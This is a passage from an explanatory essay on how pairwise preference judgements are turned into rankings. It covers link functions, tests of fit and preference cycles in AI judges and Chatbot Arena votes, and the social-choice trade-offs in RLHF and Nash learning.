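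Their remedy, the robust lottery, maximises the worst win rate over a range of possible user mixes. With the two invented groups and any mix allowed, it picks model 1 two-thirds of the time and model 2 one-third. In either group, this wins at least 40 per cent of comparisons with any single model, whereas model 1 alone wins only 20 per cent against model 3 among Spanish speakers. On the Arena data, the robust lottery divided its weight among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. On votes held back for testing, it raised the win rate in the worst-served group and lowered it modestly in the best-served ones.

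Khalaf and colleagues treat two models as tied if nobody has compared them. In the earlier sparse example, where the logistic ranked A above B and the probit ranked B above A, this rule makes every mixture of A and B a maximal lottery and excludes C and D. The method therefore leaves the order of A and B open, as the data do, but it still depends on the assumption that uncompared models are tied.

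## How well real judgements fit any link function

The choice of link would matter little if real preference probabilities nearly followed a score model and most comparisons were fairly even. Tests of fit and counts of preference cycles show how far real judgements depart from score models, and leaderboards show how much rankings depend on factors other than the link.

### A test for score models

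Makur and Singh designed a test of whether a score model with a given link F could have produced a set of judgements. For n items, they define the distance between the true preference probabilities and the model as

smallest value, over all scores r, of (1/n) · √[sum over compared pairs of (P(y beats z) − F(r(y) − r(z)))²]

The sum includes each pair twice, once in each order. If judges compare every pair, the distance is close to the root-mean-square error of the model's best possible predictions, so at a distance of 0.02 the predicted preference probabilities are typically off by about two percentage points. Makur and Singh prove that the maximum likelihood scores give a distance within a constant factor of the smallest possible, so a separate search for the best scores is unnecessary.

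An obvious way to estimate the squared distance is to fit the scores and add up the squared differences between observed and predicted win rates. But observed win rates contain noise, so this sum is positive even when the model is true. If ten people judge a pair whose true rate is 60 per cent, the squared difference averages 0.024 against a perfect prediction. The test therefore fits the scores to half of each pair's judgements and checks them against the other half. If y wins w of the m judgements in that second half, and the model predicts a win rate of q, the pair contributes

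w(w − 1) / (m(m − 1)) + q² − 2q · w/m

The first term averages exactly P², so the whole expression averages (P − q)², which is zero for a perfect prediction. A single pair can contribute a negative amount. For example, a pair with seven wins out of ten and a prediction of 60 per cent contributes −0.013.

Errors in the fitted scores make the total slightly positive on average even when the model is true. Makur and Singh therefore simulate 400 datasets from true score models and reject the model if the real total exceeds the 95th percentile of the simulated totals. This threshold is roughly 0.75n/k when judges compare every pair k times. The smallest distance that any test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk), so quadrupling the judgements per pair halves it. In simulations, the test made about as many errors as the earlier test in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce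 Model* (2024), which applies only to the logistic.

Makur and Singh applied the test to Chatbot Arena votes for sets of 5 to 21 of the most frequent models. They used at most 200 votes per pair and dropped pairs with fewer than 30. For each set, they split the votes at random many times and counted how often the total exceeded the threshold. With few models, it did in about 10 per cent of splits under either the logistic or the probit, and they consider groups of about nine models to fit well. With 21 models, the total exceeded the threshold in about 60 per cent of splits.

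The test can reject a fit even when its predictions are only slightly wrong. By the 0.75n/k rule, with 200 votes per pair, a set of 21 models fails the test once the estimated error passes about 1.4 percentage points, while a set of five fails only above about 3.1. The test becomes more sensitive as models are added, so the rising rejection rate does not prove that the fit gets worse.

The rejection may also have causes other than cycles or a wrong link. Makur and Singh recorded which model's answer voters saw first and treated the two orders as separate contests. A score model predicts the same result for both, so any tendency to favour the first answer counts as misfit under every link. Home advantage may have a similar effect in their other real dataset, basketball results for 12 NBA teams, which distinguishes home from away games. Both links fitted a few seasons of results but failed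 over longer periods. Makur and Singh conclude that one score cannot describe a team's strength over so many years.

Neither the logistic nor the probit fit the judgements for 21 models. Makur and Singh did not test links with very different tails, such as the Cauchy.

### Cycles in AI judgements

A preference cycle contradicts every link function, so cycles are more informative about the single-score assumption than a failed test of one link. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) looked for cycles in AlpacaEval, which compares models' answers to about 800 instructions, using GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges. Each judge saw every pair of answers twice in each order, and the study averaged the probabilities the judge gave each answer.

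They chose four sets of three models, with different gaps in quality, and counted the instructions on which the judge's preferences among the three answers were intransitive.

| Gap between first and second model | Gap between second and third | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Large | Small | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Small | Large | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| Small | Small | 8.5% | 20.9% |

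Coin flips would produce a cycle 25 per cent of the time, because two of the eight possible results of three contests are cycles. GPT-3.5-Turbo was therefore not much more consistent than chance. On more than 96 per cent of instructions, at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three preferences depended on which answer came first. GPT-4-Turbo was far more consistent, and its cycles were most common when the models being compared were of similar quality. All the links make almost the same predictions for such near-even contests, so changing the link would help least where GPT-4-Turbo's cycles are most common.

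Position bias explains only some of the cycles. They became more common as the order of the answers had more effect, but some remained on instructions where GPT-4-Turbo preferred the same answer in both orders. Averaging GPT-4-Turbo's judgements over both orders produced 17 to 44 per cent fewer cycles than assigning the order at random. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, averaging slightly increased the number of cycles, perhaps because it left many preferences close to 50 per cent.

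Changing the prompt helped little. Giving the judge a checklist reduced cycles slightly. Asking it for step-by-step reasoning reduced position bias but increased cycles, and allowing ties increased both. *ELSPR* (2025) cites these limited gains as a reason to remove inconsistent preferences from the data used to train AI judges.

Xu and colleagues also used a measure that can detect departures from Bradley–Terry even when the preferences contain no cycle. It predicts each of the three win rates from the log-odds of the other two, then measures how far the prediction is from the observed rate. GPT-4-Turbo again did better, with average deviations of 0.11 to 0.14, compared with about 0.26 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Because the prediction assumes the logistic link, a judge that followed the Thurstone model perfectly would also show a deviation.

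The cycles disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions. None of the 1,140 possible groups of three among the twenty models had a cycle of majorities, though a few cycles appeared when the judge saw each pair only once, in a random order. The cycles on single instructions mostly cancel out or are outweighed by consistent preferences on other instructions. Cycles from a strong judge are therefore a fairly small concern for leaderboard users, but they matter more for reward models, which learn from preferences on single prompts, where 4 to 8 per cent of the triples were inconsistent.

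Smaller violations remained after averaging. GPT-4-Turbo, as judge, rated its own answers level with GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's answers beat Claude 3 Opus's 68 per cent of the time. Under any link function, GPT-4-Turbo's answers should then also beat Claude 3 Opus's 68 per cent of the time, but they won 72 per cent. With about 800 instructions, sampling error could explain this difference.

Such differences matter more when an evaluation ranks models by their win rates against a single baseline. Xu and colleagues tried each of the 20 models as the baseline, and only 20 per cent of the models kept the same rank throughout. They then compared every model with every other and fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the results. With AlpacaEval's correction for answer length, the new ranking ordered 13 of the 190 pairs of models differently from Chatbot Arena, down from 17, and Kendall's rank correlation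 rose from 0.821 to 0.863. The improvement came from comparing more pairs and combining the results, and Xu and colleagues did not test whether another link would have done as well.

### Cycles in human votes

Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking Unraveled*, counted majority cycles of three models in two sets of human votes. The Chatbot Arena set had 244,978 votes on 57 models, with 954 to 30,416 votes per model. The other set, SLAM, had 2,858 votes on 11 models answering task-specific questions, and the votes were spread almost evenly over the pairs of models.

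The Arena votes contained 393 cycles and the SLAM votes contained 19. The 57 Arena models form 29,260 groups of three, so about 1.3 per cent of these were cyclic, or somewhat more if some pairs were never compared. In SLAM the rate was 11.5 per cent. Much of the difference may be noise, because SLAM had only about 52 votes per pair, and with that few votes a true majority of 55 per cent comes out reversed about one time in five.

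Daynauth and colleagues used a test from 1940 and found that both counts were far below the number of cycles expected from random choices. They conclude that the inconsistencies are statistically insignificant. But the test only rules out random choice, and voters can be much more consistent than that without following a score model.

The counts are also weak evidence about individual people. Arena visitors write their own prompts, so the three majorities in a cycle come from different people judging answers to different questions. A cycle could result from inconsistent voters, from groups with different tastes or from models that are good at different tasks.

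### The same votes, four rankings

Daynauth and colleagues used the same two datasets to compare four ranking methods. Elo, Bradley–Terry and Glicko all use the logistic curve. The fourth method moves imaginary voters between models at random, with a bias towards the winner of each contest, and ranks the models by how much time the voters spend at each one.

Bradley–Terry fits all the votes together. Elo goes through them one at a time and changes a model's score by

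K · (result − predicted probability)

where K is a fixed step size. Later votes therefore have more influence than earlier ones, and the scores never settle. In *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (2024), Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil note that these running scores do not converge to the true ones, whereas the batch fit does if true scores exist. Daynauth and colleagues ran Elo twice on the SLAM votes, each time using 10,000 random orderings, and the two runs ranked the same two models in opposite orders.

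Glicko gives each model a rating deviation, which measures how uncertain its rating is, and shrinks the predicted advantage when the opponent's deviation is large. A lead of 400 points normally means a 91 per cent chance of winning, but Glicko predicts 82 per cent if the opponent's deviation is 350. This flattens the logistic curve for models with few votes, and the effect fades as votes accumulate.

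The first two columns of the table give the share of consistent groups of three that kept their majority order in each method's final ranking. The other two give the F1 score (maximum 1), which measures how closely the predicted numbers of wins match the actual numbers on votes held back for testing.

| Method | Order kept, Arena | Order kept, SLAM | F1, Arena | F1, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 77.3% | 56.7% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
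| Elo | 68.2% | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 53.3% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51.4% | 51.7% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

On the evenly spread SLAM votes, the methods were almost equally good. The SLAM percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 120 groups, which suggests that there were 120 groups. If so, only six groups separate the best method from the worst. On the uneven Arena votes, the methods' rankings differed much more. The rank correlation between Bradley–Terry and Glicko was 0.81, compared with 0.99 on SLAM, even though both methods start from the same curve. How a method processes votes can therefore change the rankings even when the link function stays the same.

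Daynauth and colleagues recommend Glicko for large, uneven datasets and Bradley–Terry for most others. They advise against Elo because its results depend on K and on the order of the votes. They think Bradley–Terry had a lower F1 score on the Arena votes because it overrates strong models such as GPT-4 Turbo, which won 12,288 contests and lost 3,979. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the balance condition, under which a logistic fit predicts exactly as many wins for each model as it had in the training data. The lower score may instead come from weighting, the treatment of ties or the F1 measure itself, which rounds predicted wins down.

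### Ties and related models

The usual practice of counting a tie as half a win can change a ranking. Suppose models A and B each have 100 contests with the same opponent. A wins 52, ties 8 and loses 40, while B wins 30, ties 50 and loses 20. With ties as half wins, A scores 56 per cent and B scores 55. If the ties are dropped, A wins 56.5 per cent of its remaining contests and B wins 60, so B ranks above A.

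A statistical model can also treat a tie as a separate verdict. Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, places "no preference" in the middle of a scale that runs from a strong preference for one option to a strong preference for the other. A simple version of this idea supposes that judges declare a tie when the difference they perceive is smaller than some threshold c. With a score gap of d, the probabilities are

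- y wins: F(d − c)
- tie: F(d + c) − F(d − c)
- z wins: 1 − F(d + c)

Counting each tie as half a win then gives y an expected result of

½ · F(d − c) + ½ · F(d + c)

If F is logistic, this is the same mixture of two curves that generated the simulated verdicts in the Qwen3 experiment. A plain Bradley–Terry fit can therefore be wrong even when judges follow the logistic perfectly, only because of how the analyst counts their ties.

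The error is small at moderate rates of ties. If judges declare ties in 30 per cent of even contests, c is about 0.62, and the mixture stays within about 0.6 percentage points of an ordinary logistic with a slightly different scale. The curve becomes flatter in the middle than further out only if judges declare ties in more than 58 per cent of even contests. An evaluator who sees a plateau near 50 per cent should check the ties before concluding that the link is wrong.

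Correlated errors are another possible cause of misfit. Two versions of one model often succeed and fail on the same prompts, so much of the noise cancels when judges compare them. Thurstone's model in its general form allows for this by giving each pair its own noise level s:

P(y beats z) = Φ((r(y) − r(z)) / s)

Suppose that responses A, B and C have scores of 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and that their errors are normally distributed. Let s, the standard deviation of the difference between two responses' errors, be 0.1 for the closely related A and B and 1 for the other pairs. Then A beats B 97.7 per cent of the time, B beats C 57.9 per cent and A beats C 65.5 per cent. These rates violate strong stochastic transitivity, so no model with a single link can reproduce them. Correlated errors of this kind cannot produce cycles, because the response with the higher score always wins a majority.

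### Why the logistic and probit are hard to tell apart

Statisticians knew long before language models that different links tend to fit equally well. *A Continuum of Paired Comparisons Models* (Stern, 1990) introduced the points-race family used in an earlier example, which starts from Bradley–Terry and has the Thurstone model as a limiting case. Stern's 1992 follow-up found that all such models are nearly equivalent empirically at ordinary sample sizes.

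This equivalence is weaker than the one in *Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking* (Yellott, 1980), where two models make identical predictions, so no amount of data could separate them. The logistic and the probit make slightly different predictions. The table compares the logistic with a probit whose scores have been divided by 1.702, which brings the two curves as close together as possible.

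| Logistic score gap | Win rate, logistic | Win rate, rescaled probit | Upsets under the logistic for each upset under the probit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 72.2% | 0.97 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 88.0% | 0.99 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 96.1% | 1.2 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 99.1% | 1.9 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 4.0 |

The curves always differ by less than one percentage point. This difference is smaller than the errors Makur and Singh's test could detect, which explains why the test accepted and rejected the two links together. The misfit among 21 models must therefore come mainly from something the two links share.

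The number of judgements needed to choose between the links depends heavily on how one-sided the contests are. The table shows this for the earlier two-step chains, in which A beats B and B beats C at the same known rate. It gives the number of judgements of A against C needed to identify the right link, with a 5 per cent risk of error either way.

| Rate for each step | Judgements of A against C needed |
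|---|---|
| 60% | about 1,000,000 |
| 75% | about 7,200 |
| 90% | about 1,800 |

Chatbot Arena's early data averaged about 150 votes per pair of models. Pooling many pairs would help detect a difference of one percentage point or less between link functions, but misfit from other causes could easily hide it.

A good fit to fairly even contests is therefore weak evidence of a good fit in the tails. At a score gap of 5, the two links' predictions differ by only half a percentage point, which barely affects the average error, yet one link predicts four times as many upsets as the other. The choice of link should matter little when comparisons are dense and fairly even, because the links nearly agree in the middle of the curve. It can change the ranking when responses are connected by a sparse chain of lopsided comparisons, as in the earlier example, where the tails decided the order of the top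 two responses.

### What moves ranks on the current leaderboard

Chatbot Arena switched to Bradley–Terry in December 2023, according to Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025), and still uses it. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April 2026, names Arena-Rank as the ranking pipeline, and the site uses this Bradley–Terry code for all its leaderboards. Since July 2026 the site has also offered AutoEvals, which Arena's *Product Changelog* describes as rankings by reward models trained on millions of its users' preferences.

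For models near the top, sampling error is usually a bigger concern than the link. Arena lists a model after at least 1,000 votes, though it typically collects more. Even if all the model's opponents are evenly matched with it and have exactly known ratings, 1,000 votes leave a margin of error of about 22 points either way. In late November 2026, only 37 points separated the first model from the eighteenth. Arena now publishes a "rank spread" beside each rank, which is the range of positions that the models' confidence intervals allow. This range reflects sampling error within the Bradley–Terry fit but not uncertainty about the link.

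The choice of link can matter more for a model with an unusual set of opponents. In the earlier chain of five 60 per cent steps, suppose that a new model has faced only the weakest model and won 88.4 per cent of the time. The logistic link rates the new model level with the top one. The probit link predicts that it would win only 47 per cent of contests with the top model, a deficit of about 20 points. This difference between the links is similar to the margin of error from 1,000 votes, but more votes against the weakest model would not reduce it.

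Arena's rules make such gaps in the data possible. Every contest must include at least one publicly available model, so two unreleased models are never compared. The site also retires older models, which then cannot be compared directly with new ones. Arena states that its weighting keeps the scores unbiased however it chooses the pairs. Weighting can correct for pairs that are compared too rarely, but it cannot supply results for pairs that are never compared, so the order of those pairs still depends partly on the link function. This dependence is small because the site has many intermediate models and its contests are fairly even.

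*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) finds that retiring models makes Chatbot Arena's rankings unreliable. It also criticises the site for undisclosed private testing and for letting developers report their scores selectively. A developer that tests several versions and publishes only the best score gains from luck, whichever link function is used.

Much less is known about how well link functions fit the data used to train reward models. Many of these datasets contain only one pair of responses per prompt. If each response has its own score, such data contain no loops of comparisons (A with B, B with C, C with A) that could contradict a link function. To test whether a score model holds on single prompts, developers would have to collect repeated judgements of at least three responses per prompt, as Xu and colleagues did with AI judges.

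## What the ranking should represent when judges disagree

When one response beats another in 60 per cent of judgements, a score model treats the split as noise around one set of scores that all judges share. On that view there is a correct order, and the link function describes how often judges miss it. But the split can also come from lasting disagreement between judges, in which case no order suits everyone and fitting a link function amounts to choosing a voting rule.

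Halpern and colleagues note that treating judges as interchangeable has worked well on tasks where they largely agree. If all judges shared one set of scores, majorities, Borda scores and average utility (how much people value a response, on a numerical scale) would all give the same order, so these standards can differ only when judges want different things.

### Telling noise from disagreement

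Judges often disagree for reasons that the data don't record. A beginner and an expert may want different explanations, and one labeller may prioritise safety while another prioritises helpfulness. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell call such missing information hidden context. A model given this context could score a response separately for beginners and experts, but without it the model has to use a single score for both.

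Asking the same judges twice can help separate noise from disagreement. If everyone chooses y independently six times in ten, a person's two answers match 52 per cent of the time. If everyone has a fixed opinion, the two answers always match. People may remember their first answer, which makes noise look like a fixed opinion, so the second question should come much later. If each judge gives only one verdict, we cannot distinguish noise from disagreement on a single pair.

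### Logistic judges do not make a logistic crowd

Suppose 70 per cent of judges value A over B by 1 unit of utility, and the other 30 per cent value B over A by 3. The average difference is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so average utility favours B. The table shows how often A wins if all judges use the same rule to turn a difference in utility into a choice.

| How each judge chooses | The 70% pick A | The 30% pick A | A's overall win rate |
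|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 73.1% | 4.7% | 52.6% |
| Linear: 0.5 + 0.1 × difference | 60.0% | 20.0% | 48.0% |
| Always the preferred response | 100% | 0% | 70.0% |

With logistic judges, a Bradley–Terry fit gives A a score 0.10 higher than B's, although B is better on average. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) uses a similar example to show that RLHF can learn the wrong social preference.

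The logistic curve flattens at large differences. A difference of 1 moves a judge's choice probability 23 percentage points away from even, and a difference of 3 moves it 45 points, so each member of the minority cares three times as much but has only about twice the effect. However strongly the minority preferred B, A would still win at least 51.2 per cent of comparisons. Under the linear link, a difference of 3 has three times the effect of a difference of 1, so the response with the higher average utility wins most comparisons. The logistic behaves similarly when differences are small, because it is nearly straight there. If all the differences in the example were half as large, A would win only 49.0 per cent.

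The linear link in the table describes how people choose, so a developer cannot impose it afterwards. IPO fits a linear link to the pooled verdicts, but by then the judges have already compressed their preferences. IPO also favours A when A's win rate is 52.6 per cent.

With a third response, C, the pooled verdicts no longer follow a logistic model. If the larger group values B over C by 1 and the smaller group values C over B by 3, B beats C in 52.6 per cent of comparisons and A beats C in 61.7 per cent. A logistic model would predict 55.2 per cent for A over C, by multiplying the odds of A over B and B over C. A learned link could fit all three rates exactly, but like any other increasing link, it would still rank A first and C last, the reverse of the order by average utility.

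Aouad and colleagues show that a logistic fit recovers, up to scale, a weighted average of the judges' utilities when each utility is a weighted sum of a response's features and the feature differences between paired responses follow a normal distribution. A judge's weight is the variance of that judge's verdicts, P(1 − P), averaged over pairs, where P is the probability that the judge prefers the first response. This variance is 0.197 for a utility difference of 1 and 0.045 for a difference of 3, so the fit gives less weight to judges who are surer of their answers.

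These comparisons assume that everyone's choices are equally noisy. A person who picks B 95 per cent of the time may prefer it strongly, or may prefer it only slightly but choose very consistently. We can therefore infer the strength of a person's preference only relative to the noise in their choices.

### One population, four aims

In the invented population below, people always choose the response they value more, and every pair appears equally often. Each of the last four rows corresponds to a different aim.

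| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 51% of people | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility for 29% | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Utility for 20% | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Borda score | 51.0 | 64.5 | 34.5 |
| Copeland score | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.02 | 1.29 | 2.29 |
| Share of first choices | 51% | 29% | 20% |

The Borda score favours B, which nobody ranks last, while about half the people rank A last and the rest rank C last. Halpern and colleagues describe this as rewarding broad acceptability, which makes sense for a model that has to give everyone the same answer. The classic objection is that the Borda score favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

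Under Borda scores, the order of two responses can depend on a third. In the earlier example with five people and three colours, red ranks above blue, the majority's favourite, only because green is included. A defender of Borda can reply that including green provides information, because two people rank blue below even green and so may dislike it strongly. Suppose each person's favourite is worth 1 and their least favourite 0. Red then has a higher average utility than blue if the three people who prefer blue value red at more than one third.

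Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that a model should return blue because a majority prefers it. Majority voting compares two responses using only the votes on that pair. It counts everyone equally and needs no scale for comparing one person's satisfaction with another's, which is an advantage when verdicts do not separate strength of preference from consistency. In the table, it favours A even though A is worth nothing to 49 per cent of people.

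A ranking that respects majority preferences can still serve a minority badly. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, simulated two groups of voters, 60 and 40 per cent of the population, comparing six responses. With 2,000 comparisons per pair, a Bradley–Terry reward that was linear in the responses' features violated both a unanimous preference and the majority order in all 30 runs, while a version of Copeland's rule violated neither. But both methods ranked the same response first, so the smaller group fared equally badly under either.

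Average utility favours C, because a fifth of the people gain far more from it than the others lose. Aouad and colleagues base this aim on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Of the four aims, only this one counts how strongly each person feels. However, C would lose a majority vote against either A or B, and an average ignores how utility is distributed. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but multiplying the utilities of one person from each half gives 4 for the first and 3 for the second, which favours the more even outcome. Counting strength of feeling would also give people a reason to exaggerate. Rawat describes a trade-off between removing incentives to misreport and the quality of the final policy.

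A model can also vary its answers, giving A, B and C in proportion to how often judges rank each one first. This would keep every group's favourite in use. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that fits a small set of reward functions whose combined choices match the observed preference probabilities. Sampling from the corresponding policies preserves diversity, which they consider particularly valuable in creative work. Xiao and colleagues propose a related aim called group preference matching, which requires fairness across subgroups, and show that RLHF does not achieve it.

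The case for a mixture is weaker when a question has one right answer, because the model would reproduce a minority's mistakes. A mixture would also give many users an answer that suits someone else. In the table, the mixture's average utility is 1.35, well below the 2.29 from always giving C. Nash learning would not produce this mixture, because A is the Condorcet winner.

### How majority labels change the rule

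Many developers keep only the majority label for each pair. Bradley–Terry then ranks by Copeland score, because a response's average win rate becomes the share of opponents it beats. In the table of four aims, A's average rises from 51 to 100 per cent, while B's falls from 64.5 to 50 and C's from 34.5 to 0, so the fit ranks A first instead of B.

If judges are noisy observers of one truth, a large panel's majority label is more reliable than one person's verdict. But if their preferences differ, taking the majority label removes the minority's preferences from the data.

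Majority labelling by a small panel is a preference transform between the identity, which gives Borda scores, and the step function, which gives Copeland scores. With three labellers drawn at random, the majority prefers y with probability 3P² − 2P³, where P is the preference probability in the population. A 51 per cent preference becomes 51.5 per cent, and an 80 per cent preference becomes 89.6 per cent. Averaged over many such panels, B would still lead A by 69.1 to 51.5. A would overtake B only with about 460 labellers per pair.

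### How much average utility a rule can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how far a method can fall short of the best average utility. They assume that each person's utility for a response lies between 0 and 1, and that the person prefers y to z with probability σ(k · (u(y) − u(z))), where σ is the logistic function. The constant k, which is the same for everyone, sets how reliably choices follow utilities. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, for the worst possible population and with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 2 means a method can lose half of the achievable average utility.

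The bound for Nash learning follows from how much the logistic curve bends. Let t = k/4 be its slope at a utility difference of zero, and let c = σ(k) − ½ be the slope of the straight line from there to a difference of 1. For positive differences the curve lies between these two lines, and for every person

P(y beats z) − ½ ≤ t · u(y) − c · u(z)

The right side is linear in the utilities, so the inequality also holds for averages over people and over policies. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against every permitted opponent, including the policy with the highest average utility. If W is the Nash policy's average utility and W* the highest achievable, then 0 ≤ t · W − c · W*, and so

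W* / W ≤ t / c = (k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

If people's choice probabilities were linear in utility differences, t and c would be equal and nothing would be lost.

No method can guarantee less distortion from one comparison per person. For example, when k = 4.6, a person prefers a response worth 1 to one worth 0 in 99 per cent of comparisons. Suppose 18.7 per cent of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the rest value it at 0 and every other response at 0.1. Comparisons between any two responses then split evenly. The special response has 2.3 times the average utility of any other, but nothing in the data identifies it, and a method guessing among many responses would almost never find it.

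When nothing limits how far the trained policy can move from the reference policy, RLHF chooses the response with the highest Borda score. The proof for RLHF uses the inequality twice, so its upper bound on distortion is the square of the Nash bound. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

| Chance of preferring a response worth 1 to one worth 0 | Nash learning, the best possible guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF and DPO without a limit |
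|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| 90% | 1.37 | 1.89 |
| 99% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 99.9% | 3.46 | 11.97 |

RLHF's true worst case may be lower than the figure in the last column, but Gölz and colleagues prove that it is always worse than Nash learning's when there are at least three responses. For large k, it is at least about k, which is twice the Nash figure.

The difference grows when the policy has to stay near the reference policy. Nash learning keeps the same bound, but RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with k. Suppose k = 10 and, of every 1,000 people, 999 value response X at 0.1, Y at 0 and Z at 1, while one values Y at 1 and the other two at 0. Because of that one person, Y beats Z slightly more often than X does. If Z appears more than about 1,100 times as often as X or Y in the comparisons, the fit ranks Y above X. If the reference policy also almost never produces Z, the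 trained policy can effectively produce only X or Y. RLHF then favours Y, which has about a hundredth of X's average utility.

This example is extreme, since at k = 10 a person prefers the worst response to the best only once in about 22,000 comparisons. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion has no upper limit when the choice of one response in a pair can depend on the other, but they leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared responses come from the reference policy.

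The same concern applies to leaderboards, because their users have different tasks and tastes. Gölz and colleagues warn that the model ranked first under Bradley–Terry may have much lower average utility than the best model, and that Chatbot Arena could make this worse by sampling new and highly ranked models more often. They leave open whether Copeland scores or maximal lotteries would do better in practice.

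For a developer who wants high average utility and has only anonymous comparisons, these results favour Nash learning as protection against the worst case, but it isn't better for every population. In the table of four aims, Nash learning chooses A and achieves 45 per cent of the best average utility, while RLHF without a limit chooses B and achieves 56 per cent. These ratios also depend on the zero point of the utility scale, because adding the same amount to every utility changes no verdict but brings the distortion closer to 1.

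### Observing who disagrees

A known link function can help developers recover utilities if they can tell which verdicts came from the same person. With many verdicts from one person, a logistic fit recovers that person's utilities up to a constant, and averaging the utility differences over people ranks the responses by average utility. This ranking cannot be recovered from pooled verdicts, even if the link is known exactly. The 52.6 per cent win rate in the mixed population could also arise if everyone valued A above B by 0.10, in which case A would be the better choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that only a linear link avoids this ambiguity.

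Slightly richer data may be enough. Halpern and colleagues report that, when utilities are linear in known features, two comparisons per person can identify the full distribution of preferences under mild conditions. Asking people to choose the best of three responses can also help, as can recording how long they take to decide. But the ranking method has to take into account which answers came from the same person. Some methods, including Borda and Nash learning, never give more than an equal share of the probability to a response that loses every majority vote. Gölz and colleagues prove that their lower bound still applies to all such methods, however many comparisons each person makes. Response C in the table of four aims loses every majority vote, although it has the highest average utility.

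Aouad and colleagues replace the missing information with an assumption that people's utilities are distributed symmetrically around the average. Two responses with equal average utility then split the vote evenly, and otherwise the one with the higher average wins a majority. Their "sign estimator" searches for scores whose order contradicts as few verdicts as possible, instead of fitting a logistic probability. The mixed population above is not symmetric, so this method would also put A first.

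The researchers tested the new method on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's survey answers. They used GPT-4o-mini to estimate how likely each person would be to prefer one answer to another, then fitted utilities to these estimates. The method reduced the share of pairs ordered against average utility from about 12 per cent to 8, even though the population did not satisfy the symmetry assumption. Sorting people into two groups with separate Bradley–Terry models also improved on standard RLHF, but by less, and performance worsened with three or five groups. The test supports using the method when simulated people disagree moderately, but real judges may differ from the model's estimates.

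If a service knows which groups its users belong to, it can give them different answers. In the table of four aims, giving each group its favourite would raise average utility from 2.29 to 3.60. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, study the harder case in which groups overlap. Their algorithm keeps a mixture of responses for each group, gives each user a weighted average of the mixtures for that user's groups, and learns from one comparison per user. As data accumulate, every group gets the distortion guarantee that Nash learning gives only to the population as a whole. The distortion approaches 1 for a group whose members share a favourite, if the limit on moving away from the reference policy allows that response.

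Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using the ratings to simulate one comparison per person. With the algorithm, distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning on the whole population and 1.12 for offering all four coffees equally often. Nash learning therefore served the worst-served group less well than no training. The researchers chose the groups partly by examining a reserved sample of ratings, which may have favoured their method. Halpern and colleagues report concerns that tailoring answers to each user could narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views.
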